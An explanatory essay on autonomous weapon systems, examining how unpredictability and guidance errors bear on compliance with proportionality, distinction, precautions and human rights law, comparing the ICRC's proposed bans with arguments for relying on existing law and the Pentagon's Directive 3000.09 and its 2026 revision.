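# Unpredictability and guidance errors in autonomous weapons, and whether such weapons can comply with proportionality and human rights

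## What autonomous weapons do and what the law asks of an attack

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The person decides where and when to activate it and what kind of target it should strike. The weapon then compares sensor readings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound, weight or radio emissions, with a target profile, a general pattern such as the radar signature of a class of warship. A match triggers the strike. The person will usually not know exactly which object will trigger it, or exactly when or where. This creates a legal difficulty, because both the law of war (international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict may be fought) and human rights law require people who use force to foresee and limit the harm it will do.

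Some of these weapons are old. Many warships carry a fast-firing gun for last-second defence against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects objects closing on the ship at missile speed, and the gun fires at them without further action by a sailor. An anti-radar loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives at the source. A landmine works on the same principle with almost no technology. Its sensor is a pressure plate, and its target profile is a weight. All three fit the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence.

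Some weapons and tools that people often group with autonomous weapons fall outside the definition. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish broadcaster Anews, contrasts autonomous weapons with remotely operated drones, whose operators choose the target and fire. Missiles that only guide themselves are also outside the definition, because a person still selects the target, as when a cruise missile steers to coordinates a planner has chosen or a missile locks on to a tank a gunner has picked. So are decision-support systems, software that suggests targets or actions to people who then decide, although the distinction is less clear when an officer approves each suggestion within seconds.

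Governments took years to accept a functional definition. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions, several of which described machines nobody had. Britain's definition required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". China's required, among other things, that nobody could stop the device once it had started. A government could promise to ban such weapons without giving up anything. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the functional definition the standard view and say the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch use it.

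The same test appears in the Geneva talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the government experts' draft, specified that a weapon can meet the definition even if a person set its target parameters. The version the experts agreed in 2026 covers lethal systems, meaning those capable of striking "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this limit excludes few systems, since even intercepting a missile can kill people if the debris falls on a town.

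According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically against missiles, radars and warships, which are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves whatever their current use. Most users keep the weapons to places without civilians. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one position, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the serious exception to these limits. The ICRC also sees the limits loosening, with more offensive loitering munitions, more kinds of target and more AI in targeting. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups pointed to growing reports of testing and deployment. Outsiders have trouble checking such reports because public information does not always establish how far people took part in an individual attack, as Anews notes.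 The ICRC wants a treaty, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states agreed in November 2026 only to two more years of work, with no mandate for a binding treaty.

### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty published by the ICRC as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States and some other states never ratified it, but much of it binds every state as custom. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in a study of customary law, found that state practice has made the proportionality rule binding in both wars between states and civil wars. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules on attacks also cover purely defensive weapons.

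The first requirement is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties "shall at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants" and between civilian objects and military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it at that time brings "a definite military advantage". A tank generally qualifies by its nature, while a hotel qualifies by its use when troops sleep in it and stops qualifying when they leave. This matters for a weapon that works from a pattern fixed in advance, because the pattern can include the outline of a tank, but a truck's outline doesn't show whether it is carrying soldiers or a fleeing family.

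Article 51(4) adds a ban on indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at "a specific military objective", and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) found that lawyers and officials disagree about how specific the objective must be. Some accept a class of targets, while others insist that for autonomous weapons it must be one particular target. Few autonomous weapons could comply with the stricter reading, since their users do not choose the particular target.

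The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack which "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding, and the number of deaths afterwards does not settle whether it was lawful. If an officer orders a strike on an ammunition truck on a road that has been empty all night, and the strike also hits a bus that nobody could have foreseen, the attack may well have been lawful. If the officer knows that the road is full of buses at that hour, the attack can be unlawful even if the warhead is a dud and nobody dies.

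The user of an autonomous weapon has to make this forecast further in advance, because the weapon may be activated hours before it strikes. In the ICRC's view, the user must ensure at activation that every possible strike will comply with the law, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. The user must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's infrastructure. Military advantage changes over time too, since the value of destroying a radar depends on what else is happening. If the munition is part of a coordinated assault on an air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that the user may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole assault, but the advantage of unconnected strikes must be judged separately. This analysis rests on the ICRC's position that the attack begins at activation, and the ICRC acknowledges that views on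 this differ.

Article 57 adds duties of precaution to these bans. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). They must take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)), and must refrain from an attack they expect to be disproportionate (57(2)(a)(iii)). Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. That last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use a weapon that allows intervention when doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

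Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This is called a legal review. Reviewers must be able to anticipate how the weapon will behave in normal use, and the ICRC holds that they must repeat the review if machine-learning software later changes how the weapon selects or strikes targets.

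The law of war lets a soldier kill an enemy combatant for being one, unless that person has surrendered or is out of action through wounds or sickness. Human rights law is stricter in ordinary policing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty here, bars governments from taking life arbitrarily, so police officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against someone who threatens life. Proportionality in policing compares the force with the threat that person poses, and there is no military advantage to weigh against the lives of bystanders. The right to life continues in wartime, but during hostilities lawyers largely interpret "arbitrarily" in light of the law of war, so an attack that breaks the rules on attacks will usually violate the right to life as well. Much of the debate on autonomous weapons leaves human rights law aside. According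 to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' final report of September 2026 narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war alone.

### How errors get in

Predictability is how well a user can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances. Reliability is how often the system performs its intended function under stated conditions. Accuracy is how close a strike lands to its intended point. The distance between the two is the guidance error, and war crimes judges have had to rule on how large an error is acceptable.

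Suppose a hypothetical radar-hunting munition finds a radar and detonates on 98 of 100 trial launches, and lands within two metres of the antenna. It is reliable and accurate. An officer then launches it to circle for six hours over a coast where three enemy radars, a fishing port and a civilian airfield all transmit, some of them on similar frequencies. If the officer cannot tell which of these it will attack, the munition is unpredictable, and its reliability and accuracy only make it likelier to hit whatever it selects. It may also perform worse in war than it did in trials. As the ICRC points out, war brings hacking, spoofing (false signals fed to a sensor or receiver) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, all of which make these systems less reliable than they are in peacetime.

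The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, listed human error, failures of human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. For someone who has to foresee harm, most of these causes amount to unpredictable behaviour, guidance faults or weak supervision, which arise at different points between activation and impact.

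Unpredictable behaviour causes harm during the search, when the software matches sensor readings to the target profile. The profile may be too loose, the sensor may misread, or the software may produce a match that no user could have predicted or can explain. Any of these can send the munition towards the airfield. The problem starts earlier, at activation, when the officer relies on a forecast that nobody is in a position to make.

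Guidance faults mostly occur after the trigger, when the munition has picked out the right radar but misses it because a fin sticks or the seeker loses the signal on the way down. They can also occur earlier. If an enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position on its way to the search area, it may search the wrong stretch of coast and find only the wrong radars.

Weak supervision can matter at any point in the flight. A supervisor who fails to act allows the munition's existing faults to take effect. Someone with a working video link and an abort button could have stopped the dive at the airfield if they had been watching, had doubted the machine, and had enough time to press the button.

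Which rule applies to a mistake depends on what the weapon was attacking. The ICRC, in its casebook, first considers whether the target is lawful, and considers proportionality only if it is. The duty of precautions also applies. When the munition dives at the civilian airfield, lawyers first ask whether the officer directed the attack at a military objective and did everything feasible to verify the target. They don't start with proportionality because destroying the airfield's radar brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. An honest mistake after proper checks need not be a violation, since the legal standard is based on the information reasonably available to commanders at the time. The treaty's layout makes the distinction between the rules slightly less clear, because Article 51(5) lists disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack.

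Proportionality concerns incidental harm to civilians. For example, a munition aimed at an enemy radar may kill a family in the house next door, whether it hits the radar or misses by thirty metres. According to an ICRC report on an expert meeting about proportionality, such harm can be lawful if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect it to be excessive. That expectation must include foreseeable misses, so an officer who knows that one munition in ten lands thirty metres wide has to consider the risk to the family before launching.

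## The case for banning weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable for users to weigh the risk. By contrast, an officer who knows that one munition in ten lands thirty metres off target can at least weigh that risk. The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021. Its position paper bases most of its argument for the ban on law that states already accept, whereas campaigners rely more on ethics.

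### From activation to "blind firing"

Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that people must make all the legal judgements required by the rules on attacks. On this view, software may measure a radar pulse or match an outline, but a person must decide whether the object is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that person remains accountable for both decisions.

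An officer using an autonomous weapon must judge whether an attack is lawful before activating it, because by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. The ICRC therefore concludes that the attack begins at activation. It finds a precedent in the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it. The ICRC also treats each strike on an object the weapon selects as a separate attack. An officer who activates a system able to strike five vehicles therefore begins up to five attacks at once, and each must be lawful.

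The officer cannot assess the actual strikes in advance and so has to assess the possible ones. This is why the ICRC's standard is that "any and all possible strikes" must comply with the law, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes". The user of the hypothetical munition that circles over a coast for six hours would have to be satisfied that any possible strike at the fishing port or the civilian airfield would be lawful, as well as any strike on the three enemy radars. The user would also have to consider foreseeable changes, such as fishermen mooring beside one of the enemy antennas in the fifth hour.

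An officer can make this assessment for a ship's anti-missile gun on the open sea, but probably not near the coast. The ICRC considers the assessment feasible only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings leave few possible outcomes.

Such limits don't help if the user cannot tell how the weapon will behave within them. The target profile has to describe real military objectives, the sensor has to detect its surroundings accurately, the software and fuse have to respond properly, and the strike has to hit the intended location. The user needs to understand all of this well enough to know when it might fail. The ICRC compares this to guided munitions, where an officer who doesn't know whether a bomb steers by satellite or by laser can't judge whether spoofing or a smoke screen will throw it off. The ICRC considers using an autonomous weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if the user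 cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do.

Firing a weapon without being able to predict its effects can break the law in two ways. If, in normal use, the weapon's design prevents users from directing it at a military objective or from limiting its effects, existing law already bans it as indiscriminate by nature. If the design is sound but the user doesn't understand how the weapon will behave in a particular place, the attack is indiscriminate, even though the weapon itself remains lawful. The ICRC's examples include an officer who activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, and an officer who has no idea what besides the intended target could trigger it.

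In a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) similarly concluded that using a weapon whose operation and effects the user cannot sufficiently foresee "would most likely be unlawful".

### Learning weapons and swarms

The main weapons that the ICRC thinks may be indiscriminate by nature run on opaque software. If nobody can explain why a system produces its outputs, neither the lawyers who review it nor the officer who activates it can say what will trigger a strike. The problem is worse if the system keeps learning after activation. Even if the officer fully understood the software at first, within hours the weapon may use force under conditions it would originally have ignored.

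A swarm is a group of drones or other machines that coordinate among themselves. Each machine may follow simple, known rules while the group does something that nobody programmed. The ICRC says that users can therefore predict a complex swarm's performance only as probabilities, which depend on the conditions they expect it to meet. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system, and concludes that the system would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

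The ICRC paper's argument is weakest where it infers from a swarm's unpredictability that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place, and nobody calls artillery indiscriminate by nature for that reason. Artillery does differ from swarms, because armies have measured the spread of their shells over many firings and the spread centres on a point somebody chose, while a swarm's behaviour may depend on conditions that never came up in a trial. But the ICRC doesn't explain this difference, and a state with good trial data on a particular swarm could fairly reply that the objection doesn't apply to that swarm.

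The paper is also imprecise about machine learning. Its argument about change after activation applies only to software that keeps learning during an attack, yet its final recommendations list weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. An image recogniser that engineers stopped training before delivery doesn't change in flight. It may still be opaque, but opacity is then the only basis for the case against it.

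### How much unpredictability is too much

As the ICRC (2019) told the government experts, all autonomous weapons "will always display a degree of unpredictability" because they interact with their surroundings. A ban on unpredictable weapons, read literally, would therefore ban every autonomous weapon.

In its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC proposes treaty wording with a narrower test. It would forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use an autonomous weapon unless a human user can understand, predict and explain how it will function in normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it. The user must also be able to predict and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. In its explanatory note, the ICRC asks for prediction with "a reasonable degree of certainty" and gives no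 figure.

When the Red Cross first called for these rules, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that the debate would likely turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

The demand for explanation may prove harder to agree on than the demand for prediction. A neural network might pick out the right class of warship in ten thousand varied trials without anyone being able to explain why. Its user could predict its effects rather well, at least in conditions like those of the trials. The ICRC's wording would still seem to ban the weapon, because the user could not explain what makes it fire. Someone who cares only about harm to civilians might find that odd. The ICRC would presumably answer that without an explanation, nobody knows which new conditions will make the network fail.

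### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, even though the machine itself may be entirely predictable. A combatant who surrenders or is badly wounded can stop being a lawful target within seconds, long after the user has assessed whether an attack would be lawful. Sensor readings of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also closely resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder one.

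Signals of surrender don't solve this, because armies interpret them differently. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States take a white flag as a request to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. Civilians are also hard to classify, because a target profile cannot represent motive. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, similarly argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even with data on clothing, gestures and height.

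The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It adds that swarms of them could foreseeably kill many soldiers already out of the fight, which may amount to denying quarter, the forbidden practice of fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that police forces might adopt the weapons, probably in breach of human rights law, and that criminals or terrorists might acquire them.

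Part of the case is ethical and would hold however much sensors improved. The ICRC argues that killing by machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing.

The proposed ban covers only weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It would still allow a weapon that recognises tanks to destroy one with its crew inside.

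### Limits on the weapons that remain

Weapons that fall outside both bans would still face restrictions, because the user of even a predictable weapon aimed only at objects does not know exactly what it will strike or what incidental harm it will cause.

The ICRC would restrict targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, because their legal status is fairly stable between activation and strike and sensors can tell them from civilian objects more easily. A weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine by its sound, shape and direction of travel is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A bus carrying soldiers is a much riskier target, because it may return to civilian use before the strike. Objects that qualify by purpose, which depends on how the enemy intends to use them in future, are also unsuitable, because the user would have to encode the enemy's intentions in a sensor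 pattern.

Limits on area and duration keep the officer's assessment from becoming outdated. The larger the area and the longer the weapon stays active, the more likely conditions are to change after activation, such as a market opening or refugees taking a new road.

A cap on the number of strikes reduces how many outcomes the user has to foresee. As an illustration (not the ICRC's), suppose each strike has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong object, and the errors are independent. Fifty strikes then carry a risk of about 39 percent of at least one such error, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. If the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty target profile, the weapon may make the same mistake repeatedly.

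The strictest restriction would confine the weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. A user who doesn't know where and when a strike will happen can't estimate how many civilians will be nearby, especially in a city. The 2024 treaty wording was less strict, with limits that included avoiding "concentrations of civilians". A road with occasional traffic would meet that limit but not the stricter one.

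Finally, a person should be able to supervise the weapon effectively and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. A weapon that doesn't allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The 2019 paper called supervision and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" and warned that even well-designed intervention was "no panacea".

Under the stricter rule on civilians, the proportionality assessment becomes very easy, because with no civilians or civilian objects present, the user has little harm to weigh against the military advantage, apart from indirect effects. The ICRC would therefore make autonomous weapons comply with proportionality by keeping them out of places where the judgement would be difficult.

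### Other routes to a ban

Some supporters of a ban base their case on the limits of machines. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey both argued in 2012 that these weapons cannot track the reasoning that necessity, distinction and proportionality require, and cannot adapt when morally relevant facts change. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, held that applying broad principles to a particular situation takes "prudential judgment", which would be very difficult for a machine however much data it could process. Progress in AI could weaken these arguments. The 2021 paper allowed that machines might come to reason through much of distinction and proportionality faster and more comprehensively. The ICRC's main argument depends less on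 the limits of AI, because it assigns the legal judgement to people however good the software gets.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that self-adapting systems may change their own operating parameters beyond what operators can monitor. It argues against relying on evaluations because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This concern about test coverage is fair, though it applies to some degree to every complex machine.

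Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares the worry about reliability but does not conclude that the weapons should be banned. He wrote in February 2026 that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei cited the "basic unpredictability" of current models and that the company was "not categorically against" the weapons. On this view, the objection no longer applies once the systems become reliable.

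Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would still want some autonomous weapons banned even if their effects could be predicted. Its central demand is meaningful human control, and unpredictability is one of several ways of losing that control. The coalition's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) proposes banning systems whose triggering conditions nobody can predict or understand, and systems whose location or duration of operation nobody can limit. Its *Our policies* adds systems whose mission parameters, such as the type of target, could change during an operation without human approval. Much of this overlaps with the ICRC's proposals, and both organisations would ban weapons that target people.

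The Stop Killer Robots coalition goes further than the ICRC in valuing human control for more than its contribution to lawful results. The ICRC regards control as the guiding principle for a treaty but accepts that the text need not state it as a requirement. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complained that the Geneva talks had become so focused on legal compliance that they risked downplaying human control. It also argues that sensors reduce both civilians and soldiers to objects, and that biased software would reproduce racism and sexism in its choice of victims. It distrusts testing as a remedy, and said in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the government experts, that realistic simulations can indicate how a weapon will behave only if the weapon is simpler and deterministic.

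### The premises that opponents dispute

The "every possible strike" standard is stricter on its face than the treaty's proportionality rule, which covers only expected harm, not all possible harm. Suppose a munition has one chance in a thousand of striking a fishing boat instead of a warship. Taken literally, the ICRC's standard forbids the launch, because one possible strike would hit a civilian object. The ICRC's qualifications, such as "reasonably foreseeable" changes and a "reasonable degree of certainty", suggest that it might not. The paper doesn't specify how small a chance a user may disregard, and critics who prefer to manage risk can object to this omission.

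The standard also depends on what counts as one attack and when it begins. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (Kwik, 2024) shows that if every shot is an attack and a commander must assess each attack individually, no autonomous weapon can comply. But if a single attack includes everything after one activation, one assessment can cover a great deal of autonomous action. In an example published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law, the same operation comprises 13 attacks if lawyers count shots and 8 if they count targets. Kwik would group strikes that are close together in time and place as one attack.

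Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disputes the ICRC's view of when the legal assessments must be made. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected for attack, so nobody can fully meet it at activation, before the weapon has found a target. Because the proportionality assessment comes after verification, the user cannot complete it at activation either. This reading could lead to rules stricter than the ICRC's, with a person involved until the target is known, or to looser ones, with the machine carrying out part of the verification. The looser rules would challenge the ICRC's position that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

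Both disputes stem from a disagreement about what the rules on attacks require. Boulanin and colleagues found that some governments and experts think these rules concern only effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think the rules also require human judgement for its own sake. Both groups expect users to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects. There is therefore wider agreement on banning unpredictable weapons than on the ICRC's argument for a ban.

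That agreement makes it harder to show that existing law needs supplementing. The ICRC says that current law already bans inherently indiscriminate weapons and that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about what the current rules require, and it fears that military practice will erode those rules while the disagreement lasts. It also argues that bans work best when adopted before armies depend on a weapon, as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was.

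These reasons support a treaty that clarifies the law. They give less support to banning the targeting of people and limiting targets to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC presents partly as additions to existing law. A government could accept that firing a weapon blindly is illegal and still reject both rules. In November 2026 the United States and Russia opposed any binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

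## The case for relying on existing law, testing and limits on risk

Governments and lawyers who oppose new bans argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that testing, legal review and a commander's judgement can manage the risks of the weapons it allows. Some scholars are open to new rules but would base them on how much risk a weapon creates, since every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

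### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) made an early and forceful argument from existing law. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught international law at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity. They were responding to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards and called for a ban.

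Like the ICRC, they distinguished unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful ones. They accepted that customary law would already forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons and severely limit the use of others. They thought supporters of a ban underestimated how far this law would control the weapons.

Suppose the hypothetical radar-hunting munition confuses enemy radars with civilian transmitters only where they share frequencies. Existing law then forbids launching it over the coast with the fishing port and the airfield, but allows a launch over open sea where the only transmitters belong to enemy warships. A treaty that banned the munition as unpredictable would rule out both launches, although only the first endangers civilians. The ICRC's proposed wording partly avoids this problem, because its test is whether a weapon is predictable in normal or expected circumstances. Drafters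 would still have to decide whether the crowded coast counts as a normal or expected circumstance.

Schmitt and Thurnher also called an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Keeping people in control takes a large staff (at least 55 for a single Predator drone, by one estimate they cited). An enemy can jam the link between operator and aircraft, and future combat may move too fast for operators to keep up. Autonomous weapons might also harm fewer civilians than the weapons they replace, and a ban based on speculation about their future form would lose that benefit.

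The argument about speed fits badly with reliance on a commander's judgement. If combat is too fast for people, the commander must judge before activation, and that judgement can only be as good as the forecast it is based on. Supporters of existing law therefore need predictable weapons as much as the ICRC does, but they dispute whether a treaty should set the required level of predictability.

One of their arguments is now out of date. In 2013 they called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "left the drawing board", though they did not count supervised defences such as the Patriot missile system. According to Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, by 2023 combatants had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It is less clear how often anyone has used that mode.

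Their point about lost benefits is also weaker against the ICRC's proposals than against the general ban they were criticising. Users can presumably predict a weapon that spares civilians by reliably hitting its intended targets, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover it. The point is stronger against the ICRC's demand that users be able to explain the weapon, and against the proposed ban on targeting people, since both could exclude weapons that perform well.

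Critics can also object that existing law leaves each state to review its own weapons. Article 36 does not oblige the state to publish the result, and no outside body checks it. Two states could review the same munition, reach opposite conclusions and never learn that they disagreed. A defender of existing law can answer that a treaty without inspections would share this weakness, and that the states with the most worrying weapons might not join. The United States stayed out of the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Schmitt and Thurnher attribute this partly to its government's view that debates over banning weapons tended to go off course.

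### What the Pentagon requires

The United States governs its autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same rule covers semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets that an operator has selected.

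The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government white paper of August 2018 called it "a flexible term" and said that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and setting. An officer can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without steering it or approving each shot. This again assumes that the officer knows what the weapon will do.

The directive relies on testing to supply that knowledge. Testers must establish with "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises when parts of a system interact.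 After the first operational tests, they must test later changes to check that critical safety features still work. The armed services must watch for changes in the design or the battlefield that call for more tests.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by striking equipment, such as incoming missiles.

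As written, the directive comes close to what the ICRC wants. It calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A government that followed it strictly would probably reject many of the weapons the ICRC regards as too unpredictable. The directive is therefore good evidence that a careful state could control these weapons without a treaty.

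The directive is weaker evidence that a state will do so. It gives no maximum error rate. It makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not set them. According to the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. That is reasonable, since only a weapon that never fires carries no risk. But the department that wants the weapon also decides what is acceptable, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required notice of any such waiver.

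Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but thought the directive did not adequately address the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

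The public can't easily tell how strictly officials apply the rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department was still largely silent in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress's defence committees should know more, because a law passed for the 2025 budget year requires annual reports to them through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

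### The revision ordered in June 2026

The directive is departmental policy, so the executive can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that.

There appears to have been no public report of a new text by early December. On 16 September, after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the current rule. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publicising it, although the law requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. The content of the revision is therefore not publicly known.

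The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions outside those intended. This demanding standard addresses the worry that a weapon will fail in conditions where nobody tested it. The memorandum does not mention the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it neither protects nor removes it.

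The deadline worried Senator Gallego (2026), who asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops and warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the human judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would bring some decision-support systems under rules written for weapons.

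Other Pentagon documents from 2026 favour speed. Revised targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, states that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

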